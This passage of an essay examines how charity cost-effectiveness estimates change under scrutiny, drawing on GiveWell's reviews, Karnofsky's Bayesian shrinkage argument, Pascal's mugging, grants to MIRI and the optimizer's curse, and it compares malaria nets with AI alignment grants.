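- A larger discount for differences between the studies and today's programmes, in line with the one for deworming, would lower it by at least 10%.
- Four studies that GiveWell had left out would lower it by 14%.
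- A smaller effect on women's incomes would lower it by 16%.
- Letting the income gains fade over time would lower it by 3% to 10%.

Some of these adjustments overlap. Including all of them except the one for fading lowered the estimate for nets by 29%. A reader then found a mistake in the critique's adjustment for women. Correcting it reduced that adjustment from 16% to 6%, and the combined fall became 26%.

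For deworming, the critics found a second long-term study, from China. Averaging it with the Kenyan trial raised the estimate by 22%, but adjusting for the differences between the two settings lowered it by 22%. They also thought GiveWell should cut its cash transfer estimate by 38%, because other studies showed that recipients started out richer than GiveWell had assumed.

One reader who makes such estimates professionally found it encouraging that most of the changes were between 10% and 30%, and thought GiveWell would learn more from rough estimates of new programmes than from perfecting the existing ones. One of the critics replied that they had found most of the problems in a couple of hours, and that small changes can still redirect millions of dollars. Both points seem right. The corrections were too small to make nets a poor use of money, but large enough to move a programme from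 just above GiveWell's bar to just below it.

In 2023, GiveWell's staff also criticised their own work on four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more research (Clark, 2025, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*). They expected the fixes to rule out $5 million to $40 million of grants, and to justify a similar amount of new ones, out of about $325 million.

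### Why cash transfers went up

In 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash transfers to three or four times the previous figure. According to GiveDirectly (2024), the increase came from new estimates of how the money affects local economies, recipients' consumption and child mortality. The main evidence on local economies was a large trial in western Kenya, where recipients spent their money in nearby shops and markets and their neighbours' incomes rose too. Earlier estimates had counted little or none of this benefit to neighbours.

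The Happier Lives Institute had examined the same programme two years earlier and argued for a 38% cut. Its argument concerned a number already in GiveWell's spreadsheet. The later increase was much larger and came mostly from benefits that the spreadsheet had barely included.

For now, GiveWell still measures programmes against its old estimate of the value of cash. A programme it rates at 10 times this benchmark is therefore only about 2.5 to 3.3 times as good as giving people cash, by its current estimate. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations* explains that standard cash transfers still fall short of the 6 times benchmark required of programmes meant to raise incomes. GiveWell is paying $4.6 million to test three variants that might do better.

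### GiveWell's reviews of its own grants

In 2025, GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of past grants, which compare what staff predicted with what they believe happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two grants in Nigeria, one that did better than predicted and one that did worse.

New Incentives pays small sums to parents who bring their children to be vaccinated. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant to prevent 4,300 deaths and now thinks the number is 7,900, mainly because the programme cost about $20 per child instead of $40. The programme had grown and become more efficient, and the Nigerian currency had lost value, so dollars bought more. Twelve days after publishing this review, GiveWell found that an error had made its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for the charity 27,000 instead of about 45,000.

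The other grant paid Helen Keller Intl to give young children vitamin A. GiveWell had predicted 2,200 fewer deaths and now thinks the number is about 450. New data showed that fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements without the grant. In 2026 GiveWell also re-examined the trials, which had found a 19% fall in deaths on average, and now expects a fall of 1% to 11% in the places it models. Even so, it rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark, about the same as its first estimate for Nigeria, because it can now choose places where children are more likely to benefit.

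The most instructive review concerns a grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers, which Evidence Action installs beside wells and springs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add chlorine to their containers before filling them. The grant appeared to succeed. The charity installed slightly more dispensers than planned and spent 8% less than expected in the first two years. Its own surveys found that 56% of people treated their water, against a forecast of 55%.

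A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use. In September 2025 GiveWell lowered its estimate from 7 to 5 times as good as cash, and the expected number of deaths prevented from about 9,000 to 7,600. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* describes a later independent survey in Uganda and Malawi that found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million. If the benefits fell in proportion, the grant was only two or three times as good as cash. GiveWell did not renew the grant.

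Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* openly describes what went wrong. Volunteers who promoted the dispensers supplied the lists of households to survey, and these lists favoured known users. The people collecting the data worked alongside the staff running the programme, and everyone wanted it to succeed. Supervisors had checked a sample of the interviews, but this only confirmed that the surveyors had followed the procedure.

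AI safety grants have more in common with GiveWell's grants for advising governments, where the main difficulty is telling what would have happened anyway. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five such programmes, which had received about $45 million, and concluded with little confidence that they had probably done about as much good as it first estimated. In Tanzania, the share of health facilities stocking a pneumonia drug rose from about 48% to 90%. Supplies of medicines that the programme had not targeted rose more slowly, which suggests that the advice helped.

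In India, a charity advised states on giving schoolchildren iron tablets. Surveys it commissioned showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points. Government data showed a rise of 17 points, and about the same rise in states that had received no advice. GiveWell had forecast that the programme would be 12 times as cost-effective as giving cash, and later revised this to 8 times, with a range from 2 to 16. Other GiveWell staff, considering whether to renew the same grant, estimated 19 times. The estimates of 8 and 19 differed partly because of newer assumptions about anaemia and partly because of different guesses about how far coverage would have risen without the advice.

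Alex Cohen, who leads the team responsible for the reviews, told donors in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that such estimates are "pretty noisy". The difference between a programme's score of 8 times cash and GiveWell's bar of 10 may therefore be noise, though it is easy to treat it as real and turn the programme down.

### Do estimates shrink under scrutiny?

The table lists these cases, along with a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron and vitamins to flour in India. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) describe that programme as far more cost-effective than expected, because it reached more people and spent less than planned.

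| Programme | Earlier estimate | After checking | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillageReach | Under $1,000 per life saved | Substantially higher cost, no figure | Delays, rising costs, doubts about the pilot |
| No Lean Season | About 30% more consumption in migrants' families | No effect | Loans did not increase migration at scale |
| StrongMinds | 9 times cash | 3.7, then 5.3 | More trials, publication bias, smaller household benefits |
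| Malaria nets, 2012 to 2026 | $2,300 per life saved | $5,500, then about $4,100 | Inflation, new locations, revised model |
| Cash transfers | 1 (the benchmark) | 3 to 4 | Benefits to neighbours, consumption and child survival |
| New Incentives | 11 times cash | 25 | Half the expected cost per child |
| Vitamin A in Nigeria | 24 times cash | 2 to 11 | Less deficiency, more supplements from other sources |
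| Chlorine dispensers | 7 times cash | 5, before a survey found far fewer users | Biased monitoring |
| Iron tablets in India | 12 times cash | 8 (another team: 19) | Unclear what the advice added |
| Fortify Health | Near the funding bar | Far higher, no figure | Faster growth, lower costs |
| Nets in Congo, 2023 grant | About 25% fewer child deaths | About the same | None needed |
| Pneumonia drug in Tanzania | Around the funding bar | About the same | None needed |

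Seven of the twelve estimates fell, three rose and two stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that estimates shrink when checked, since several of these programmes are well known because their estimates changed. GiveWell's reviews of past grants are a fairer sample, though GiveWell chose which grants to review. Of the seven estimates in the table that GiveWell reviewed, three fell, two rose and two hardly moved. One of the three that fell was for the iron programme, which another team thought had done better than forecast.

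Early estimates seem more fragile. The estimate for VillageReach relied on one pilot, and No Lean Season's measured effect disappeared when the programme expanded. The estimated cost for nets, which is based on many trials, has roughly doubled over 14 years, and much of that was inflation. But some long-studied estimates also changed substantially. GiveWell had estimates for cash and vitamin A for years, both supported by randomised trials, before the estimate for cash rose by a factor of three or four and the estimated deaths prevented by vitamin A fell by a factor of five.

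Most of the surprises in the grant reviews were in quantities that are fairly easy to measure, such as the cost per child or the number of people using a dispenser. The reviews usually kept the earlier estimate of the effect on each person. For example, GiveWell has no new trial of New Incentives' programme, and the dispenser review did not retest how much chlorine reduces child deaths. The errors in the original estimates could therefore be larger than the revisions.

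GiveWell also picked nearly all these programmes because they looked unusually good. Choosing the highest estimates tends to favour those that are too high by chance, so some disappointment was likely even if GiveWell's staff were unbiased. Cash transfers were the exception, because GiveWell kept them as its benchmark however they scored. The programmes that GiveWell turned down are seldom checked again, so nobody knows how many of them it underestimated. New Incentives could easily have been one of them, because Cohen remembers its estimate being close to the funding bar while staff debated whether to fund it.

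## Donations to the Singularity Institute and the case for discounting large estimates

In 2009, GiveWell thought its best charity could save a life for under $1,000. Some donors were also weighing a claim by Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. She estimated her own organisation's impact at about eight lives saved per dollar, which would make it some 8,000 times as effective as GiveWell's best charity.

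The institute was founded in 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It wanted to work out how to give a future AI far more capable than people "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with what humans want. Salamon presented an estimate of the work's value at the institute's 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis, her inputs were a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives, which multiply to 490 million expected deaths. She gave a prospective donor a figure of eight lives per dollar, calling it very crude. The figure counted only people already alive.

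The doubtful input in Salamon's estimate is how far a dollar lowers the risk; the 7% risk itself is not outlandish. With 7 billion people, lowering the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 700,000 lives in expectation, so eight lives per dollar means $87,500 per basis point. At that price, $61 million would remove the entire 7% if the last dollar did as much as the first. Coefficient Giving committed more than five times that sum in August 2026 alone, and few people in the field think the risk has gone. This does not refute Salamon, who was describing the next dollar of a very small budget, but it shows how cheap she thought the problem was.

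Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters thought the exact numbers hardly mattered, and told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would put charities working on it ahead of all others. By the time GiveWell published *Singularity Summit* (2010), several people had asked for its view of the institute. Karnofsky agreed that the risks from AI could be enormous but did not think the institute was a strong place to donate. A year later he published a general argument against estimates of this kind.

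### Three reviews against two hundred

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that many donors ranked charities by estimated value alone and ignored how much evidence lay behind each estimate. In effect, he argued, they were choosing a new restaurant with three five-star reviews over an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, though most people would trust the older one more. One of his examples was Will Crouch's case for a deworming charity, which took the DCP2 figure as given and allowed only for waste.

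The website BeerAdvocate corrected for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. With the same numbers, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the older one scores (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70. Ten is arbitrary, but a single imaginary review would be enough to reverse the order of these two restaurants. The choice of number matters more when the scores are closer. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had let obscure beers overtake the famous ones.

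A charity estimate has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed using the estimate error instead, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the truth. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics.

### The shrinkage formula

Let t be the true value of a donation. Before seeing any estimate, the donor has a prior probability distribution for t. Suppose this prior is normal (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The donor then sees an estimate x, which equals t plus a random error. The error is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation e.

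By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible t, once the donor has seen x, is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of getting x if that t is the true one:

exp(−(t − m)² ÷ 2s²) × exp(−(x − t)² ÷ 2e²)

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in t, so the result is another bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which requires

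(t − m) ÷ s² = (x − t) ÷ e²

Solving for t gives the adjusted value:

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

The mean of the adjusted distribution is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its inverse variance (one over its standard deviation squared). If s and e are the standard deviations of the prior and the error, the adjusted distribution has a variance of 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²), which is smaller than the variance of either. BeerAdvocate's rule is a special case, because the variance of the error in an average rating is inversely proportional to the number of reviews.

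Karnofsky's illustrations used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10.

| Standard deviation of the estimate error | Calculation | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 ÷ 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 ÷ 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.11 ÷ 1.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 ÷ 1.01 | about 0.1 |

The estimate is unbiased in every row, so its errors are as likely to be negative as positive. It still needs a discount because donations truly worth 10 are much rarer than donations worth about nothing. Most estimates of 10 therefore belong to ordinary donations whose value was overestimated.

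More evidence reduces the discount, but slowly. If a hundred people independently estimated 10, each with an error of 10, their average would have an error of 1 and the adjusted value would rise from 0.1 to 5. If they had all relied on the same doubtful input, the adjusted value would stay near 0.1. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* concludes that donors should examine a charity from several unrelated angles. This is harder in AI safety, where most estimates start from the same few guesses about how dangerous AI will be.

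### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a well-known parody of the argument that any chance is enough. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that, multiplied by the tiny probability that he is honest, it exceeds the value of the wallet. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the victim thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger is honest. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, and the victim hands over the wallet because the offer has an expected value of 100 days.

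Karnofsky thought the formula dealt with the mugger. Keep the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the claimed value be X. The claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the standard deviation of the error at X as well. The adjusted value is then

(X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5 after adjustment, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, the adjusted value falls as the mugger's claim grows.

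Karnofsky concluded that ad hoc discounts can be far too small, even when they sound severe. If a donor assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim of a million is entirely nonsense, the expected value is still 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, whereas the formula gives one millionth.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 for every claim, the adjusted value would be X ÷ 101, and the mugger could always justify handing over the wallet by raising X. For larger claims to count for less, the error has to grow faster than the square root of the claim. That seems reasonable for a stranger inventing numbers, but less obviously so for a researcher who multiplies a population of 7 billion by a few probabilities, since the population makes the answer large without making it less certain.

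The size of the discount also depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. Only about one donation in 10²³ should be at least ten standard deviations better than average. Suppose instead that a project has a small probability p of being worth a large amount X and is otherwise worth nothing. An estimate of X with a standard error of X is 1.65 times as likely if the project is worth X as if it is worth nothing, so the estimate raises the expected value only from pX to about 1.65pX. Larger claims count for less, as Karnofsky said, if payoffs ten times as large are less than a tenth as common, but they count for more if such payoffs are more than a tenth as common. Nobody has data on how common large payoffs are among projects to prevent extinction.

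### Which prior?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior. He compared it to expecting someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. Giving What We Can had made such adjustments informally since before its launch. But Ord did not think a normal or log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugging. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so that errors multiply instead of adding. Even global health programmes do not fit a log-normal curve exactly, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

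Karnofsky answered that his main points did not depend on that particular shape of prior, and that Giving What We Can's published rankings followed the unadjusted DCP2 figures, whatever its members did in private. He was right about the rankings. A log-normal prior does support a large discount for rough estimates, but it does not by itself make larger claims count for less. If the prior and the error both have a spread of a factor of ten around a typical value of 1, a claim of 10,000 shrinks to 100 and a claim of a million shrinks to 1,000.

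David Barry, the GiveWell supporter who later checked its deworming model, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He started from a rounded DCP2 figure of $100 per life saved for schistosomiasis charities and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. A charity at that cutoff is 1.65 standard deviations better than the typical one, so a wider spread implies a worse typical charity. He worked out four cases, and thought GiveWell believed in the widest spread and Giving What We Can in the narrowest.

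| Spread of the middle 95% of charities | Barry's prior, per life saved | Adjusted figure if the estimate's error is one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | $260 | $240 |
| Factor of 100 | $670 | $460 |
| Factor of 1,000 | $1,700 | $620 |
| Factor of 10,000 | $4,500 | $670 |

Barry soon noticed that he had left out a step. His figures describe what to expect before using the estimate, and this prior still has to be combined with the estimate. The last column combines them using Amodei's formula. The four answers are then closer together, because someone who thinks charities differ enormously also has more reason to believe that one of them is exceptional.

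The centre of the prior is harder to settle than its width. Karnofsky asked whether one should compare a deworming charity with the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity or the average altruistic act. Nobody had figures for any of them. This choice could decide whether the Singularity Institute looks better than GiveWell's best charity, which GiveWell estimated saved a life for $1,000. Suppose that a donor's prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, and that Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar could easily be wrong by three. If the prior is centred on $1,000 per life, the adjusted estimate for the institute is about $400 per life, which is still better than GiveWell's best charity. If the prior is centred on $100,000 per life, the adjusted estimate is about $26,000 per life, which is far worse.

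Karnofsky chose not to write down his prior, because he believed his intuition drew on far more experience than he could list and that formalising it would make it worse. He admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to. Amodei also thought people should use the formula to see that an estimate is misleading, not to compute a better one. He wrote that calculating the expected value of a donation was like explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He did not expect ever to face a real choice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity, because he thought private donors could do so little about future technologies.

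A commenter signing as Jonah S. objected that the best projects may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition is bad at noticing such differences. This seems a fair criticism of Karnofsky's position, because the gut feeling that a claim is too good to be true is about equally strong whether the claim is exaggerated a thousandfold or a millionfold.

GiveWell continued to estimate cost-effectiveness. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell's staff prefer to apply scepticism to individual inputs, as they do when they multiply the deworming trial's result by 0.13. Shrinking the final estimate as well would count the same doubts twice. If they removed the adjustments to the inputs, they would shrink the final estimate towards a prior specific to each programme.

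### What philosophers made of the mugger

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story as a dialogue. Pascal has lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld suggests that he allow for mistakes in his own probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. His guess about a particular mugger is then worthless, and the right probability is always the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's guess and offers a reward whose expected value, according to that guess, is one and a half times the value of the wallet.

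If Pascal overestimates the chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the offer is really worth only 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If he underestimates it, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the offer worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore refuse muggers who look honest and pay those who look dishonest. Shrinkage moves estimates toward the prior, so it raises those that are below it.

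Russell then assumes that Pascal's errors follow a bell curve in orders of magnitude. Pascal expects a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two orders of magnitude, and his estimates are typically off by three. Russell calculates that Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, enough to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. That factor looks mistaken, because with these inputs the median of the adjusted distribution is about 590 times lower than the estimate. Expected value depends on the mean, which is 2.6 times higher than the estimate because there is a small chance that the true probability is thousands of times higher. Guy Srinivasan, a reader of GiveWell's post, had found a related mistake in Amodei's write-up, which treated the mean and the median of a log-normal error as the same. When Srinivasan redid the calculation, he still found that very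 uncertain measurements rarely justify a large adjusted estimate.

Russell's broader conclusion does not depend on the size of the discount. The discount is finite, so a large enough reward still outweighs it, and allowing for error cannot rescue expected value theory from the mugger in principle. It can still help with the practical problem, which Russell illustrates with donors choosing between nets that ward off fevers and a speculative attempt to build magical machines. These donors are trying to estimate very small probabilities, with nobody inventing rewards to exploit them, and how far they should correct their estimates depends on the kinds of mistakes they tend to make.

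### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

The 2011 argument would apply to any charity with a large and shaky estimate. In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned to this one in particular and explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He had three objections to its case:

- An all-powerful AI with "Friendly" goals would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
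- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user.
- The institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

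He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, set itself few tests that it could fail, and seemed to believe without much evidence that its staff were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky expected that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk by encouraging people to build agents. This objection goes beyond the 2011 argument, which shrinks a large positive estimate towards zero. The result is still a small positive number, so a donor with no better use for the money should still give. If the work probably does harm, the donation isn't worthwhile even for that donor. Karnofsky thought that withholding money would serve the institute's own mission better.

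He repeated his 2011 objection to the argument that even a tiny chance of success would be enough to justify donating. He also noted that the institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Michael Vassar, agreed with him and thought people should support it only if they believed it was a strong organisation with a strong case.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute and later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, accepted much of the criticism. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had solved most management problems by reading expert advice, asking people who had solved them before and doing what they said. Several of the institute's advisers told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. He did not concede the point about tools,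 because he thought getting the mathematics of a powerful AI right was nearly as hard whether its designers called it a tool or an agent. Another commenter, a system administrator, said that once a program reliably gives good answers, people let it act on them to save themselves the trouble, much as AI companies have since done with their chatbots.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year and called the field an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

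Karnofsky was still wary of large estimates in 2014, when he told Yudkowsky in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* that guesses at how many people might live in the future were "very speculative". He had mostly changed his view of why experts were silent about the risks of AI. As he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he used to assume that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments that they didn't bother to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the next year with a message close to the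 institute's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it won a good deal of praise, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. None of them used his distinction between tools and agents, so he gave that distinction less weight.

Karnofsky also became less insistent on feedback. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that many people in the history of philanthropy had done great good mainly by thinking carefully, without being able to try things and adjust. He tried to allow for successes being better remembered than failures. He still considered feedback very valuable and thought that people who try to do as much good as possible tended to underrate it.

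In terms of the 2011 formula, he had raised his prior for speculative projects and decided that the lack of expert support was weaker evidence against this project than he had thought. Both changes are reasonable, but he made neither by observing whether the institute's work made AI safer.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute, by then called MIRI, $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Its review had been unusually thorough. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results chosen by MIRI. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers judged the combined results to be about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help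 if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy accepted that few people were qualified to judge the research and that its own verdict was uncertain. It therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but still made a smaller one. Its reasons for giving included MIRI's early work in explaining why AI systems might not share human values, the researchers MIRI had drawn into the field, and the hours MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy did not expect to renew its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

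The next grant, in 2017, was for $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one MIRI result, on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had more confidence that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This argument resembles the one Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, but it is more careful, because a nontrivial chance is much larger than an infinitesimal one. However, Open Philanthropy did not say how large the chance was, and one enthusiastic reader among about a dozen is unreliable evidence.

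Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. The largest grant followed in 2020, when MIRI (2020) announced $7,703,750 over two years, including $1.46 million through a partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. With the rest of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy was then paying for about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The four grants totalled $14.6 million, which would save 117 million lives at Salamon's 2009 rate.

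## The optimizer's curse: why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

Karnofsky's formula shows how far to trust a single estimate. But donors usually compare several estimates and fund the option with the highest one, which tends to be too high by luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased.

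### Three options worth nothing

Their simplest example has three options, each truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over many repetitions, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, the middle one 0 and the lowest −0.85. The errors average 0 across all three options, but the chooser always picks the option with the highest estimate, and so expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

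The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, it is about 2 standard deviations of the error in the estimates, according to a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). Funding several options reduces the disappointment but doesn't remove it. A foundation that splits its money equally among the options with the ten highest of those 30 estimates will still overestimate their value by about 1.1 standard deviations on average.

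The choice itself does no harm here, because all the options are equally good. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the optimizer may be making perfectly good decisions and still be too optimistic about what they will achieve. He considers someone who doesn't yet know which of several situations will arise and will have to choose between two options in whichever one does. A foundation might plan one grant in case AI progress speeds up and another in case it slows down, picking the better-looking of two candidates each time. If it then averages the estimates for its picks, weighted by the chance of each future, the result will be too high.

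Gelman published a paper on this problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. One remedy it offered is to simulate the whole process of estimating and choosing many times and see how far the total overshoots. The other, which Smith and Winkler also use, is to treat the options as one group and shrink their estimates towards the group's average. Gelman counts three citations of the paper by other researchers in almost 20 years, and suspects this is partly because of its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

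### When the options really differ

Smith and Winkler then gave the three options different true values, evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1.0, for example, the options might be worth −1, 0 and 1. The estimates still have a standard error of 1, and the chooser now picks the best option 73% of the time. The highest estimate averages 1.22 and the chosen option's true value averages 0.68, so the average disappointment is 0.54.

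The 2006 paper had put that disappointment at 0.22. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed a problem, which turned out to be a mistake in the simulation. The table shows some figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

| Spacing between true values | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
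| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler were right that disappointment falls as the options move further apart, but it falls much more slowly than they reported. At a spacing of 2.0, the published figure was only a quarter of the correct one. Anyone can rerun this simulation and compare the estimates with the true values, because Smith and Winkler chose the true values.

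### When shrinkage changes the ranking

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser called "rather straightforward", is to shrink each estimate towards a prior before choosing. Karnofsky later applied the same remedy to charities. If the prior and the size of the errors are right, the adjusted estimate equals the option's true value on average, even for the option that ranks highest.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse often doesn't change the decision. If all the options have the same prior and equally large errors, the correction moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the prior mean. With a prior mean of 0 and equal weight on the prior and the estimate, estimates of 10, 6 and 4 become 5, 3 and 2. The donor should still fund the same grant, but expect half as much from it.

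The order can change when the errors differ in size. Suppose a donor's prior for grants has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Grant A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, and grant B has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5.

- For A, the adjusted value is (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.
- For B, it is (1 + 10/25) ÷ (1 + 1/25) = 1.4 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.35.

B looked more than three times as good as A but is now the worse choice. Its estimate would have to be above 27 for B to be the better choice.

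In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated how much such reversals matter. The simulation had 30 charities, whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with a typical estimate error of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with a typical error of 200. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who backed the top speculative charity.

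Shrinkage multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A donor using the adjusted figures chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and made the right choice 75% of the time.

This simulation gave speculative charities the same range of true effects as grounded ones. titotal points out that the discount depends on how widely the errors vary relative to the true effects. If the speculative charities' true effects had also varied four times as much, both groups would have kept 80% of their estimates. The best-looking speculative charity would then have saved four times as many lives, on average, as the best-looking grounded one.

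### Malaria nets and alignment research

A donor comparing malaria nets with alignment research faces errors of very different sizes. GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with nets has roughly doubled in 14 years, so it seems reasonable to assume a typical error of a factor of 2. For an alignment grant, sensible people can disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of success alone.

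As an invented example, suppose a donor estimates that an alignment grant is 100 times as good as nets. For both options, the donor's prior is that a typical charity is a tenth as good as nets appear to be, with a spread of one order of magnitude (a factor of 10). Because the errors multiply, the calculation uses orders of magnitude, so the prior is −1, the estimate for nets is 0 and the estimate for the grant is 2.

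- The error for nets is 0.3, so their estimate keeps 92% of its distance from the prior: −1 + 0.92 × 1 = −0.08, or 0.83 times the original estimate for nets.
- The error for the grant is 2, so its estimate keeps 20%: −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, or 0.4 times the original estimate for nets.

By these medians, nets are about twice as good as the grant. A donor who maximises expected value should compare means instead, which are about 1.0 for nets and 3.3 for the grant. The grant's mean is higher because there is roughly a 2% chance that it is at least 25 times as good as nets. If alignment grants vary by two orders of magnitude instead of one, the grant's median rises to 3.2, making the grant better on both measures.

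The donor has good reason to disbelieve the factor of 100, but the optimizer's curse does not show that nets are the better buy. That depends on how much alignment grants truly vary and whether the donor would bet on a 2% chance, neither of which concerns the quality of the estimate.

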